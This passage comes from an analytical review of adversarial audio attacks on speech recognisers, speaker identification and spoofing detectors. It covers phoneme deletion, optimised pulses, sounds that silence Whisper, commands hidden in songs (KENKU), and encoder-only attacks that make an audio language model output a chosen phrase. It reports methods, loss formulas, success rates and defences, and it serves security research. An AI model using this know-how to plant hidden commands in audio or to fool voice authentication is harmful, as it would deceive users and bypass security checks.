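Abdullah and colleagues used the deletion attack to try to make a system name the wrong person, whereas the hidden commands described earlier kept the speaker's identity intact. They enrolled ten men and ten women from TIMIT in Azure's speaker identification service, using seven sentences from each, and kept each speaker's other three sentences for testing. They altered one phoneme in a test sentence and counted the attack as successful if the service gave different names for the original and the altered version.

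Vowels were again the most vulnerable. SSA deletion was more likely to succeed than DFT deletion, but had to delete more. Abdullah and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need to alter one phoneme in every eight words, or one in every 33 phonemes, for a high chance of misidentification.

The TIMIT recordings average 32 phonemes, so altering one phoneme in every 33 means altering about one per sentence, which is what the experiment tested. The experiment doesn't show how often a single altered phoneme would work in a longer recording, or whether one in every 33 would be enough there.

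It is also surprising that such a small change worked at all. If the service names the speaker with the most frames, as in the scheme described earlier, altering six of 298 frames could reduce the right speaker's lead over another by at most 12 frames. The attack would then succeed only if the result was already close. Azure may combine the evidence differently. But with about 20 seconds of speech for enrolment and three for each test, many results may have been close. Abdullah and colleagues don't report how many unaltered sentences the service attributed to the right speaker. A change from one wrong name to another would also have counted as a success.

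Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, altered recordings so that DeepSpeech would output one of 16 chosen phrases. The changes also shifted the numerical profile that a speaker recognition model computes from a voice. Vowel shifts towards the neutral vowel in the middle of the mouth and consonant substitutions accompanied the changes. This supports the idea that a change aimed at the words can disturb the evidence of who is speaking, but these changes were tailored to DeepSpeech and not confined to one phoneme.

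### Short sounds optimised against a model

The deletion attack is untargeted, and getting a chosen output is harder. *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022) describes an attempt to change a single phoneme in the transcript, such as turning German "Frau" (woman) into "frei" (free). The attack program still altered frames throughout the recording, because the CTC training objective scores the transcript as a whole.

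Li and colleagues designed AdvPulse to get a chosen output from a short sound, with full knowledge of the target model. Their program looks for a pulse δ that works whatever the victim says and whenever the pulse starts. It minimises the average, over many recordings x and delays τ, of

L(f(x + δ_τ), y) + α·‖δ‖

where δ_τ is the pulse delayed by τ, y is the output the attacker wants, and L is large when the model gives a different one. The second term keeps the pulse quiet, with α setting how much quietness matters. A further term makes it resemble an everyday sound such as birdsong.

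With half-second pulses, Li and colleagues' attack produced the chosen speaker in 96.9% of digital tests and the chosen command in 96.8%. However, the speaker clips lasted only 1.75 seconds and the commands one second, so the pulse covered 29% of each clip and 50% of each command. In a preliminary test, a pulse of about 0.16 seconds changed the speaker label for one recording, even when it fell in a pause between words. In a separate comparison of pulse lengths, pulses longer than 0.2 seconds succeeded more than 90% of the time.

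A pulse in a pause can work because these models pool information from all frames before giving one answer. If the pulse shifts a feature by 10 units in 19 of 173 frames, the average over the recording shifts by 1.1. The attacker can choose the direction of that shift by optimising the pulse, whereas deletion can only remove what is already in the recording.

An attacker doesn't even have to alter the speech. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) put a quiet 0.64-second sound before each recording. Whisper writes its transcript one piece at a time and stops when it outputs an end-of-text marker. The team used the model's internal gradients to adjust the sound, making Whisper as likely as possible to output that marker first.

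They made one such sound for each of eight Whisper models, and each sound silenced its model on 97.8% to 99.7% of unseen audiobook recordings. A random sound of the same length had no effect. The recordings that the sounds failed to silence were mostly long, and their transcripts were still much shorter, almost entirely because words were missing. Very short sounds worked less well, especially on larger and multilingual models. At the shortest length, printed in the paper as 16 seconds but presumably 0.16, success fell to nearly zero on every multilingual model.

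The explanation based on earlier output fits this case exactly, because one wrong decision at the start ends the transcript. Liu and colleagues obtained similar effects without relying on Whisper's marker. They attacked 13 open models from four families, including CTC models, by placing an optimised sound of about one second before the speech. The untargeted version pushed the internal representation of the speech as far as possible from its normal state, which raised the average WER to 118%. In the targeted version, the models produced the attacker's chosen transcript 93.4% of the time. A brief sound can therefore disrupt the transcription of everything that follows, even in models whose outputs don't depend on one another, but Liu and colleagues had to design the sound for that purpose.

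Sounds not designed as attacks can also cause large errors in current recognisers. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) treats ordinary noises as "accidental" attacks when they make Whisper invent text. According to figures cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. The rate varied with the length of the recording, which suggests that the model's dependence on its own earlier output is partly responsible. However, a sentence with one damaged phoneme still contains plenty of real speech, and none of these later studies repeated the single-phoneme deletion on a current recogniser.

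## What can an attacker do with a local copy of the feature extractor?

The sounds that silenced Whisper were calculated using the target model's internals, which an attacker can't access on a closed commercial service. Feature extractors are easier to obtain. The MFCC formula is public, and open-source libraries implement it. Companies and universities also publish trained speech encoders, neural networks that turn a recording into features for other models. With a copy of either, an attacker can calculate offline how any change to a recording affects its features.

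Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *KENKU*, write the MFCC calculation as

MFCC(x) = C·log(B·|Ax|²)

where A stands for the DFT of each frame, B for the mel filters and C for the cosine transform. Each step has a derivative, so a program can calculate how a small change to any sample would move the coefficients. It can then adjust all the samples together in a helpful direction, and repeat. The early attacks that rebuilt speech from MFCCs ran the formula backwards. KENKU instead searches for a recording that has the right features and also sounds unlike the command.

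### Matching the features of a chosen phrase

The attacker chooses a phrase, such as "open the door", and has a synthetic voice speak it. With y for that recording, the program looks for a recording x′ that minimises

L = ‖MFCC(x′) − MFCC(y)‖ + λ·Lₚ

The first term, the acoustic feature loss, is small when x′ has nearly the same features as the spoken phrase. A model that receives nearly the same features will probably give the same transcript, so the attack is targeted even though the calculation does not use a recogniser.

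The second term, Lₚ, is the perturbation loss, and its form depends on what the audio should sound like:

- For a hidden command, Lₚ = −‖x′ − y‖, which rewards samples that differ from the spoken phrase.
- For what Wu and colleagues call an integrated command, x′ = x + δ, where x is a song and δ is the added sound. Here Lₚ = ‖δ‖, which keeps the change to the song small.

The weight λ sets how much the perturbation loss counts relative to the feature loss. Suppose one altered song has a feature loss of 2 and a perturbation loss of 0.10, while another has 5 and 0.04 (invented figures). With λ = 10, the totals are 3.0 and 5.4, so the first song has the lower total because its features are closer to the command's. With λ = 100, the totals are 12 and 9, and the second song has the lower total because it is closer to the original song.

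The hidden-command loss is a poor measure of disguise. The sign-flipped toy frame sounds the same as the original, but it would get the best possible score for a frame of that power (‖x′ − y‖ = 13.3).

The song form has a different difficulty, because the song may be much louder than the command in some bands. Suppose the command has a tone of amplitude 2 in one band. If the song's tone there has an amplitude of 1, adding a tone of amplitude 1 in the same phase makes them match. But if the song's tone has an amplitude of 10, the program must cancel most of it with an opposing tone of amplitude 8. Filling quiet bands takes much less added sound than emptying loud ones, so the added sound is likely to resemble the command itself.

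### Success rates and queries

Wu and colleagues tested both forms in 2023 on speech services from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFLYTEK. Each form succeeded with all ten test phrases on all five services. A phrase counted as a success if at least one recording produced exactly the intended transcript. With 60 phrases and no further tuning, the average success rate was 94.0% for hidden commands and 98.7% for songs.

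The attacker still needs some queries to find a suitable λ for each service. Wu and colleagues use a binary search over whole numbers between about 10 and 100, which takes roughly seven steps. They don't report the number of queries, but if each step tests ten phrases once, the search uses about 70. The same λ then works for other phrases.

They also played the recordings from a laptop to Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa on a phone in a quiet room. They opened each assistant by hand, so the attack didn't have to imitate an activation phrase, and allowed three plays per recording. These are the averages for the 60 phrases:

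| Distance | Hidden commands | Commands in songs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 71.1% | 55.6% |
| 30 cm | 54.4% | 43.3% |
| 50 cm | 28.9% | 20.6% |
| 100 cm | 17.8% | 13.3% |

Tuning helped at close range. With the original ten phrases, all hidden commands worked at 10 cm, but only 26.7% did at one metre.

### Did matching features hide the command?

Wu and colleagues collected 50 answers for each recording from native English speakers online. They also tested hidden commands made with the 2019 method of reversing short windows. The method's inventors had never tested it on listeners.

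| Hidden commands | Understood after one play | Understood after two plays |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from MFCCs (2016 method) | 59.8% | 80.4% |
| Reversed windows (2019 method) | 46.4% | 71.0% |
| KENKU | 46.0% | 69.8% |

The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, so the optimisation did not clearly hide the words better than simple reversal. KENKU did succeed more often over the air. At 10 cm, it worked 100% of the time, compared with 63.3% for reversal.

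The songs seemed much better disguised. Only 16.4% of listeners heard someone talking, and 3.2% identified the command after two plays. The average SNR was 12 dB, so the song had about 16 times the power of the added sound.

A later test of KENKU gave a very different result. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), three of whom also co-wrote the KENKU paper, compared it with their own attack in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. In their test, 38 participants listened to commands hidden in songs. They recognised 63.7% of the KENKU commands after two plays through a laptop's speaker and 70.0% through headphones, and they reported background speech in 93.7% of the answers for the laptop speaker. Different songs, settings or listeners could explain part of the gap, but the higher figures are what one would expect if the program mostly fills quiet bands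 with something like the command.

Fang and colleagues also found that KENKU succeeded with all ten phrases on Microsoft's service, nine on OpenAI's, eight on Tencent's and none on Alibaba's. They suspect Alibaba had updated its system since the earlier test.

### Must the target use MFCCs?

If the target uses features that keep more detail, such as log-mel values, matching MFCCs no longer guarantees a match.

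Wu and colleagues therefore tried open-source recognisers with other features, including DeepSpeech 2 and a wav2vec 2.0 model. All ten phrases worked on each. They don't say whether these recordings were songs or hidden commands. This matters because a KENKU hidden command starts as the spoken phrase with noise added, so it may keep parts of the phrase that MFCCs leave out, and a recogniser could be responding to those.

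Fang's test is stronger evidence because it used songs. OpenAI's service ran Whisper large-v2, which takes log-mel values, and it still transcribed nine of ten commands. Matching the broad shape of the spectrum seems to be enough for many models that receive finer detail, though this depends on how well they tolerate differences in the features they receive.

### Altering learned features and rebuilding the sound

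In June 2026, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, presented an untargeted attack that alters learned features and then turns them back into sound:

x_adv = V(E(x) + δ)

Here E is WavLM-Large, a public speech encoder that learned from recordings without transcripts (self-supervised learning). V is HiFi-GAN, a vocoder, or network that generates a waveform from features. Both are frozen, so the program changes only δ, which now alters features instead of samples.

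δ can be at most a tenth the size of E(x). If a recording had just two feature values, 3 and 4, their length as a vector would be 5, so δ could have a length of up to 0.5. Adding (0.3, −0.4), for example, would give 3.3 and 3.6. The limit doesn't restrict the waveform in the same way. Even with δ = 0, the vocoder generates samples that differ from the originals, so SNR is a poor measure of how the result sounds.

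KENKU has a destination in feature space, namely the features of the chosen phrase. An attacker who merely wants a wrong transcript has no such destination, and WavLM's features alone don't show which changes would cause one. Liao and colleagues therefore use a second recogniser, called a surrogate, whose internal workings they know. For English, it is Whisper-small. The program adjusts δ to increase

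−ln p(correct transcript | x_adv)

where p is the probability that the surrogate gives to the correct transcript. This value is 0.1 when p = 0.9 and 4.6 when p = 0.01. The program is rewarded for making the correct transcript unlikely, whatever replaces it, so the attack is untargeted.

Two penalties discourage sudden jumps between frames and excess energy above 6,000 Hz. Removing both made the audio worse and lowered the error rate. Liao and colleagues suggest that the penalties guide the search towards features that the vocoder can turn into convincing speech. Without the attack term, the word error rate was 6.6%, compared with 4.75% for unaltered recordings, so rebuilding the audio added few errors by itself.

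### Error rates and defences

Liao and colleagues tested the English recordings on Whisper-small with and without defences. The table compares their attack with VMI-FGSM, which adds optimised noise to the waveform and was the strongest of the other attacks against most of the defences.

| Whisper-small | WER, unaltered | WER, feature-vocoder | WER, VMI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.8% | 75.4% | 78.8% |
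| Adversarial training (four versions) | 5.7–5.9% | 67.2–71.3% | 30.3–39.1% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 68.4% | 42.0% |
| WaveGuard (transforms the audio) | 6.8% | 57.0% | 55.4% |
| AudioPure (cleans it with a generative model) | 6.2% | 70.9% | 42.4% |
| PVP Vote | 4.8% | 78.6% | 78.3% |

The 75.4% for the undefended model isn't a black-box result, because that model, Whisper-small, is also the surrogate. The new attack's clearest advantage is against adversarial training, which prepares models for small changes added to the waveform, whereas the vocoder produces an entirely new waveform. Against WaveGuard and PVP Vote, the attack did barely better than VMI-FGSM. In Mandarin tests, its character error rates stayed between 65% and 75% under all the defences.

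Against undefended models other than the surrogate, the attack caused a WER of 53.0% on Whisper-large, 42.1% on a Wav2Vec2 recogniser and 39.8% on a HuBERT recogniser. This suggests that similarity to the surrogate matters more than the features that WavLM shares with other encoders. WavLM extends HuBERT's design, so HuBERT should have been among the most vulnerable if the attack worked mainly through shared features, but it was less vulnerable than Whisper-large.

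Automatic quality ratings fell only slightly, with one of them, NISQA, going from 3.71 to 3.53 on a five-point scale. Ten volunteers judged 86% of the pairs of original and altered clips to be indistinguishable, and their transcripts of the altered clips had a WER of 5.47%. In a small playback test with three speakers, the altered recordings caused a WER of 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for unaltered recordings played the same way. Liao and colleagues don't name the recogniser in that test. If it was Whisper-small, the result doesn't show that the attack transfers through the air.

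### Compared with changes made by rule

The earlier attacks change the signal by a fixed rule, such as reversing short windows or deleting faint components, and use the target's outputs to set the strength of the change.

| | Reversal | Deletion | KENKU | Feature-vocoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Signal processing | Signal processing | MFCC code | Encoder, vocoder and surrogate recogniser |
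| Queries to the target | Usually under 10 per recording | Up to 15 per recording | About 70 per service, then tests | None |
| Computation | Under a second | Little | About 2 seconds (hidden) or 30 seconds (song) on a GPU | About 10 seconds on a GPU |
| Output | Chosen phrase | Any error | Chosen phrase | Any error |

Reversal already let an attacker choose the phrase by choosing what to record. KENKU mainly adds the ability to put a phrase inside other audio, and this takes only modest computation. The three earlier song attacks in Wu's comparison took 30 to 60 minutes per recording because they ran a recogniser at every step.

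The attacks also depend on shared features to different degrees. Reversal needs only a front end that discards phase, while KENKU needs the target to respond to roughly the same spectral shape that MFCCs describe. The deletion and feature-vocoder attacks don't need a shared extractor. The deletion attack relies only on recognisers handling missing detail badly. The feature-vocoder attack shapes the audio with WavLM, whose features Whisper never uses, and relies on the surrogate and the target making errors on similar speech.

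### Does a learned encoder still count as a front end?

Logically, the f(φ(x)) argument doesn't require φ to be a formula. It applies equally to several products that share a frozen encoder.

*Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) tested a counterpart of KENKU for learned features on Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts speech. Using the encoder but not the language model, the researchers optimised a single quiet sound that, when added to any recording, gives it nearly the same encoder features as a chosen phrase. Across three collections of unseen speech, the system output the chosen phrase in 72.8% to 92.6% of cases, depending on the phrase, while random noise never worked. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) showed that an untargeted attack can also work without the language model,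 by pushing the encoder's features away from their normal values.

*More Simplicity for Trainers, More Opportunity for Attackers* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on speaker recognition that treats fixed and learned extractors alike. The researchers first identified the target's extractor from a list that included MFCCs, which are fixed, and d-vectors and x-vectors, which are learned voice profiles. To do this, they made recordings tailored to each candidate and observed which ones fooled the system. After about 300 queries, they could make further recordings offline. The average success rate was close to 100% on four commercial services and 70% on seven voice assistants.

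An x-vector network does most of the speaker recognition, and the stage after it may compute little more than a similarity score. If the network counts as part of the front end, very little of the system remains to count as the model. An attacker who has the target's encoder knows some of the target's trained weights, which is why Ziv and colleagues call their attack "gray-box". Their notation separates the fixed log-mel calculation from the learned encoder that follows it.

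It is therefore clearer to use "front end" only for the fixed processing and to call the encoder a shared part of the model. Ziv and colleagues tested only one system, so they did not show that the same sound would work on another product with the same encoder.

Developers can also retrain an encoder to make it less sensitive to attacks. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) studies this for Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and WavLM, partly with attacks designed to move their internal features as far as possible. A fixed formula can't be retrained, so developers would have to replace it or make the model that uses its output more robust.

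## Do altered recordings work on other systems and over a phone line?

The deletion attack fooled every recogniser that Abdullah and colleagues tried, but they tuned new recordings for each one. In their overview of related attacks, they list separately whether a method transfers, meaning that an attacker can apply it afresh to another system, and whether a sample transfers, meaning that the same recording also works on another system. A dissident who can't query the government's recogniser needs a sample that transfers.

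### An estimate without replay

To estimate how often samples transfer, Abdullah and colleagues used the recordings of 1,000 common words, altered by SSA deletion. Each of five recognisers had its own set of recordings, altered just enough to fool it. If M_g is the average MSE of the set made for recogniser g, the estimated chance that recordings made for recogniser f also fool g is

P(f → g) = (recordings made for f with an MSE of at least M_g) / (all recordings made for f)

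| Made for | Google phone | Sphinx | Google ordinary | Wit | Deep Speech 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google phone | 100% | 42% | 78% | 83% | 87% |
| Sphinx | 21% | 100% | 74% | 81% | 80% |
| Google ordinary | 13% | 22% | 100% | 65% | 70% |
| Wit | 6% | 14% | 10% | 100% | 52% |
| Deep Speech 1 | 3% | 12% | 7% | 31% | 100% |

The 42% in the first row means that 420 of the 1,000 recordings made for Google's phone model were at least as distorted as the average recording made for Sphinx. The calculation compares distortion levels without running any recording through a second recogniser, so the 42% doesn't measure how many of them Sphinx would get wrong.

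A small example with invented figures shows how far the estimate can be from the truth. Suppose recognisers A and B fail on four words at these levels of distortion (MSE in thousandths):

| Word | Fools A | Fools B | Does A's recording fool B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "one" | 2 | 3 | No |
| "two" | 4 | 5 | No |
| "three" | 6 | 7 | No |
| "four" | 8 | 1 | Yes |
| Average | 5 | 4 | |

Three of A's four recordings reach B's average of 4, so the estimate is 75%, but only one of the four fools B, so the true rate is 25%. The estimate can also be too low. Only two of A's recordings reach A's own average of 5, which gives 50%, although all four fool A. For the same reason, the formula would give 100% on the diagonal of the published table only if every recording in a set had the same MSE. Abdullah and colleagues presumably filled in the diagonal because they already knew each recording worked on its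 own recogniser.

They could have made a better estimate from the data they had by comparing the two levels word by word, as in the last column. For any one word, both searches delete the weakest components first, so the larger deletion includes everything in the smaller one. The comparison would therefore predict the result correctly as long as deleting more never makes a wrong transcript correct again. Replaying the recordings would have given a definite answer. With five recognisers there are 20 pairs, so a full test would have taken 20,000 queries, compared with up to 75,000 to make the recordings.

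The published figures also don't fit the formula. In the phone model's row, 42% of recordings reach Sphinx's average and 78% reach that of Google's ordinary model, so Sphinx's average must be higher. But in Wit's row, 14% reach Sphinx's average and 10% reach the ordinary model's, which means Sphinx's must be lower. Perhaps the averages cover different words for different pairs, but the paper describes a single average for each recogniser.

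### Why robust models seem to give better samples

Recordings made for Google's phone model have estimated transfer rates of 42% to 87%, compared with 3% to 31% for those made for Deep Speech 1. This difference follows almost directly from the method, because the search stops at the smallest deletion that causes an error, and a robust recogniser fails only after a large one. Recordings made for such a recogniser therefore have a high MSE, and more of them exceed the other recognisers' average MSEs.

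A replay test would probably show the same tendency, because deleting more of a word makes it harder for any recogniser to identify. But this also lowers the audio quality, and the attacker could get a similar effect without a second recogniser by deleting more.

Abdullah and colleagues advise tuning recordings on a hard model, since they should then work on any weaker one. To find out whether the target is weaker, they suggest comparing how well the two systems transcribe the same recording. This comparison requires querying the target, which the attacker cannot do in their worst case.

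### Attacks optimised against one model

Most other audio attacks, like AdvPulse and the sounds that silenced Whisper, use a model's internals rather than a fixed rule to find a quiet sound δ that changes the output. The sound is therefore fitted to that model's weights.

In *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), a review with the same first author as the two Florida papers, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues tested whether such recordings transfer. They trained separate copies of one recogniser with the same architecture, data split, settings and random seeds, and found transfer "extremely unlikely" even between these copies. The copies can still differ slightly because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order. The researchers consider attacks on feature extraction less dependent on the model.

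Targeted attacks may transfer worst because every letter has to come out as intended. Suppose a command has 20 letters, and each has a 90% chance of coming out as intended on a second recogniser. If these chances are independent, the whole command succeeds only 0.9²⁰ = 12% of the time. An untargeted attack needs only one letter to change, so even a 10% chance of change per letter gives it an 88% chance of success. A targeted attack on an image classifier usually has to get only a single label right.

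Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, identified six factors that affect targeted transfer: input type, MFCC extraction, recurrent layers, output type, vocabulary size and sequence length. Olivier and Raj note that this analysis used a model for short speech commands, and single out recurrent layers and vocabulary size as limits on transfer. Several of the six factors relate more to the task than to the model's weights, which may be why attacks failed to transfer even between near-identical copies of a model.

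Chen and colleagues dispute that transfer almost always fails, and some later results support them. In *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods*, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023) made 20 recordings that speech services from Baidu, iFlytek and Alibaba were meant to recognise as "turn off the light". An ordinary optimised attack worked with one or two of the 20, depending on the service. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during optimisation, raised this to between 11 and 13, and a method that made the attack less sensitive to scale raised it to between 12 and 14.

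Adding random noise during optimisation also helped, but inconsistently. Noise of up to ±4,000 on the 16-bit sample scale gave 8 to 10 successes, ±12,500 gave none, and ±20,000, which completely covered the original recording, gave 11 or 12. The test used 20 recordings and one command, so it's hard to tell which of these differences are real.

Guo and colleagues submitted each recording to the service after every tenth step of the optimisation, 200 times in all, and counted a success if the service transcribed the command even once. These were therefore not pure tests of transfer either, and an attacker who could submit only one finished recording would do worse.

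### The exception for wav2vec 2.0

Olivier and Raj tested transfer between recognisers trained on the same audiobook speech. Their untargeted attack changed each recording at an SNR of 25 dB, and their targeted attack was meant to make the recogniser output one of three chosen sentences. In the last column, 0% would mean that the second model output exactly the chosen sentence. An LSTM is a type of recurrent network, and a transformer is a newer design that directly relates all parts of a recording to one another.

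| Made on | Tried on | WER, untargeted | WER against the chosen sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder | LSTM with decoder | 121% | 86% |
| Transformer encoder | LSTM with decoder | 14% | 96% |
| LSTM encoder | Transformer with decoder | 34% | 108% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | Base, 100 hours | 80% | 48% |
| Base, 100 hours | Base, 960 hours | 84% | 61% |
| Base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 large | 46% | 91% |
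| wav2vec 2.0 large | Base, 960 hours | 37% | 63% |

On unaltered speech, all these recognisers had a WER of about 3% to 6%.

Both models in the first row use the same trained encoder, which was enough for the untargeted attack to transfer but not the targeted one. The two wav2vec 2.0 base models also started from the same encoder, which had learned from speech without transcripts. They then learned to transcribe, one from 960 hours of labelled speech and the other from 100. When the attack was transferred between them, the second model output roughly half the chosen words.

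Half the words is far from a working command, but Olivier and Raj knew of no earlier targeted attack that had transferred between speech recognisers at all. The last row surprised them most, because the large model has a different architecture and did not start from the same weights. They conclude that wav2vec 2.0's design and training method contribute to transfer, along with shared weights. The evidence for this is thin, because the targeted tests used only 100 recordings and the attack largely failed in the other direction, from base to large.

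Another of their attacks didn't need a transcript. It pushed the features c(x) from the shared pretrained encoder as far as possible from their normal values by maximising

‖c(x + δ) − c(x)‖²

At 20 dB, this gave the two fine-tuned base models WERs of 82% and 96%. The large model stayed at 10%, and the four recognisers outside the wav2vec family at 8% to 23%. The base models had much higher error rates because of the shared weights.

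Raj and Olivier then worked with Abdullah on a larger study of the question, first released as *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) and then as *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2023). They concluded that recognisers built on self-supervised learning are "uniquely affected" by transfer. This qualifies the earlier review, which appeared before such recognisers became common.

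### Public models and their private copies

Many organisations now fine-tune a public speech model, which means training it further on their own recordings, and keep the result private. In October 2026, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues tested in *TransferBreaker* whether keeping the model private protects it from attack. They fine-tuned four public models, including two versions of Whisper, each on about 30 hours of speech in Polish, Portuguese or Arabic.

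The attacker has the public model but never queries the private model fine-tuned from it. The attack is untargeted and keeps the SNR at 27 dB or more, so the added sound has at most about 1/500 of the speech's power. It raised the average WER of the fine-tuned models from 16.4% to 92.6%. The average on the public models was about 136%, so fine-tuning reduced the damage but still left the transcripts useless.

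More fine-tuning hardly made the models more resistant to the attack. Nafez and colleagues trained two of them on 1,000 hours of speech from the Polish parliament, testing them along the way. Between 30 and 1,000 hours, the word error rate under attack fell by only four or five percentage points, to around 82%, while accuracy on unaltered speech kept improving.

Their defence, also called TransferBreaker, makes such attacks part of the fine-tuning. With f for the private model, h(x) for its internal features, h₀(x) for those of the public model and d for the number of features, training minimises

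L(f(x), y) + 4·L(f(x + δ), y) + 2.5·(1/d)·‖h(x + δ) − h₀(x)‖²

where y is the correct transcript and L is large when the model's output differs from it. The first term rewards accuracy on ordinary speech and the second on attacked speech. The third keeps the private model's features for an attacked recording close to the public model's features for the clean one. Half the time, δ comes from an attack on the public model alone, and otherwise from an attack on both models together.

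| Training | WER, unaltered | WER, attack made on the public model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

Standard adversarial training is meant to protect the model against every small change. TransferBreaker focuses on changes that work on the public model, and does better on both measures. But an attacker who knows the defence can apply it to the public model using other recordings, then make the attack on the resulting copy. In tests on Polish and Portuguese, this raised the WER to between 37% and 49%, compared with 17% to 33% for attacks made on the undefended public model.

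These results make it unsafe to assume that optimised attacks never transfer. But the attacker starts with an earlier version of the target's own weights, so the results don't show that attacks transfer between unrelated systems.

### Do different models need the same parts of a recording?

Whether a deletion transfers to another model depends on which parts of a recording each model needs. Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me*, studied this with 13 classifiers that recognise emotions in speech, music genres or artificially generated voices. Their program removes frequencies from a recording until it finds a small set from which one model still gives the same answer with at least half its original confidence. They then gave this reduced recording to the other models for the same task.

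| Task | Possible answers | Same answer from another model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 7 | 18% | 14% |
| Music genre | 10 | 26% | 10% |
| Real or fake voice, two datasets | 2 | 55% and 48% | 50% |

(The percentages for emotion and fake voices are averages of the published results for each pair of models.)

Kelly and Chockler describe transfer between the fake-voice detectors as much higher than for the other tasks, but with only two possible answers, the average is no better than chance. Results for individual pairs ranged from 19% to 88%, which suggests that some detectors favour one answer when little of the recording remains. All three detectors accepted near silence as real.

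A genre classifier usually changes its answer when a recording contains only what another classifier needs. This fits the deletion attack's premise that models depend on details that aren't essential to the task. It also suggests that these details differ between models, so a deletion that harms one model might not affect another.

None of the 13 models transcribes speech, though. When Kelly and Chockler gave the reduced voice recordings to a speech recogniser, its transcripts were almost identical to those of the originals (a similarity of 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1). The frequencies that mattered to other detectors hardly affected the recogniser. Their program also searches for the parts of a recording that one model relies on, whereas the deletion attack removes the faintest parts.

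Unlike in the wav2vec 2.0 results, models built on the same pretrained encoder did not agree more often than other models. A shared encoder may matter more when an attack is designed to disrupt it.

### Speaker verification and spoofing detectors

The deletion attack's transfer table covers only speech recognisers, and its speaker identification test used a single service. In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, Kassis and Hengartner (2023) tested far more speaker systems, but their goal was to get past the kind of login a bank might use, where the caller has to repeat a random phrase. Three systems must accept the recording: a speaker verifier, a speech recogniser that checks the words, and a spoofing detector meant to distinguish human speech from artificial speech.

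Artificial copies of a voice were already known to fool speaker verifiers, so the main obstacle is the detector that checks for artificial speech. Kassis and Hengartner found that signal changes not tailored to any model could make detectors accept artificial speech while the speaker verifier still accepted the voice and the speech recogniser still accepted the words. They tested 14 detectors, five speaker verifiers (including Amazon's commercial service) and two commercial speech recognisers. The attack got past all three checks within six attempts up to 99% of the time. If the attempts were independent, a 99% rate would mean that each one succeeded about 54% of the time.

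Kassis and Hengartner's attack also worked over the telephone. Some defences weakened it, especially in combination, but it remained effective. They argue that it worked across detectors because the detectors had all learned to rely on the same few easily forged cues. Their tests are stronger evidence than the transfer table for the deletion attack, because they gave their recordings to the systems and recorded the decisions. However, the tests concerned the detection of artificial speech, so they provide little evidence about whether removing faint components would make another system name the wrong speaker.

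### Through a mobile phone call

A dissident's altered speech must still fool a government's recogniser after passing through the phone network. Abdullah and colleagues took recordings that had already fooled a recogniser and played them over a call that went through Twilio, a service that places calls from software, and AT&T's LTE network to an iPhone 6. They recorded the sound at the phone and gave it to the recognisers again.

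Overall, DFT deletion survived the call better than SSA deletion. The recognisers differed in which version they handled better:

| Recogniser | Handled better after the call |
|---|---|
| Wit | DFT deletion |
| Deep Speech 1 | SSA deletion |
| Google's ordinary model | SSA deletion |
| Sphinx | No difference |

Deep Speech also withstood many of the DFT deletions, even though it did better against SSA.

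Abdullah and colleagues suggest that SSA makes finer changes to the signal, which the phone network's compression destroys. They expect stronger compression to increase this effect. Speech codecs do discard fine detail, because they send a compact description of each short stretch of sound, and the receiving phone builds an approximation from it. But Abdullah and colleagues didn't test the explanation by running the recordings through different codecs.

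It also leaves part of the result unexplained. A codec can add faint energy to bands that the attack had emptied, and adding faint noise had helped recognisers in the group's later experiments. If this were the reason, DFT deletion should become less effective than the other attack, because it empties individual frequencies completely. Compression alone also can't explain why Wit and Google's ordinary model differed, since a codec works the same way whichever recogniser receives the call. However, each recogniser had its own set of recordings, so the codec was not compressing identical sounds.

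A simpler explanation is that the changes were small. SSA deletion often caused an error with less distortion than the call itself added to ordinary speech. The search also chose the smallest deletion that worked, so a small further change could easily restore the correct transcript. An attacker could allow for this by deleting somewhat more, though this would lower the audio quality.

The phone network also causes transcription errors, so a wrong transcript after the call doesn't prove that the deletion survived. Suppose the call undoes the attack on 50 of 100 words but makes the recogniser get 20% of ordinary words wrong. Ten of those 50 words would still be transcribed wrongly, so the attack would seem to have survived in 60 cases instead of 50. The altered words should have been compared with unaltered ones sent through the same call, but the paper doesn't mention such a comparison.

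The call test and the transfer estimate also cover separate problems, since the call test sent recordings back to the recognisers they had been made for. A dissident who doesn't know the government's system would need one recording that both survives the call and fools an unfamiliar recogniser. Abdullah and colleagues sent only their speech recognition attacks through the network. They expect their speaker identification recordings to survive a call too, because the same program makes them.

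## Do listeners miss the change, and do later tests confirm the effect?

The deletion attack helps a caller only if the person at the other end still understands the speech. Abdullah and colleagues tested this with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. An automated phone call played each participant a recorded conversation of about a minute, with some phrases altered, and the participant typed out the words. Nobody told the participants about the alterations. Of the 89 people recruited, 23 didn't finish and five took the test twice, which left 61.

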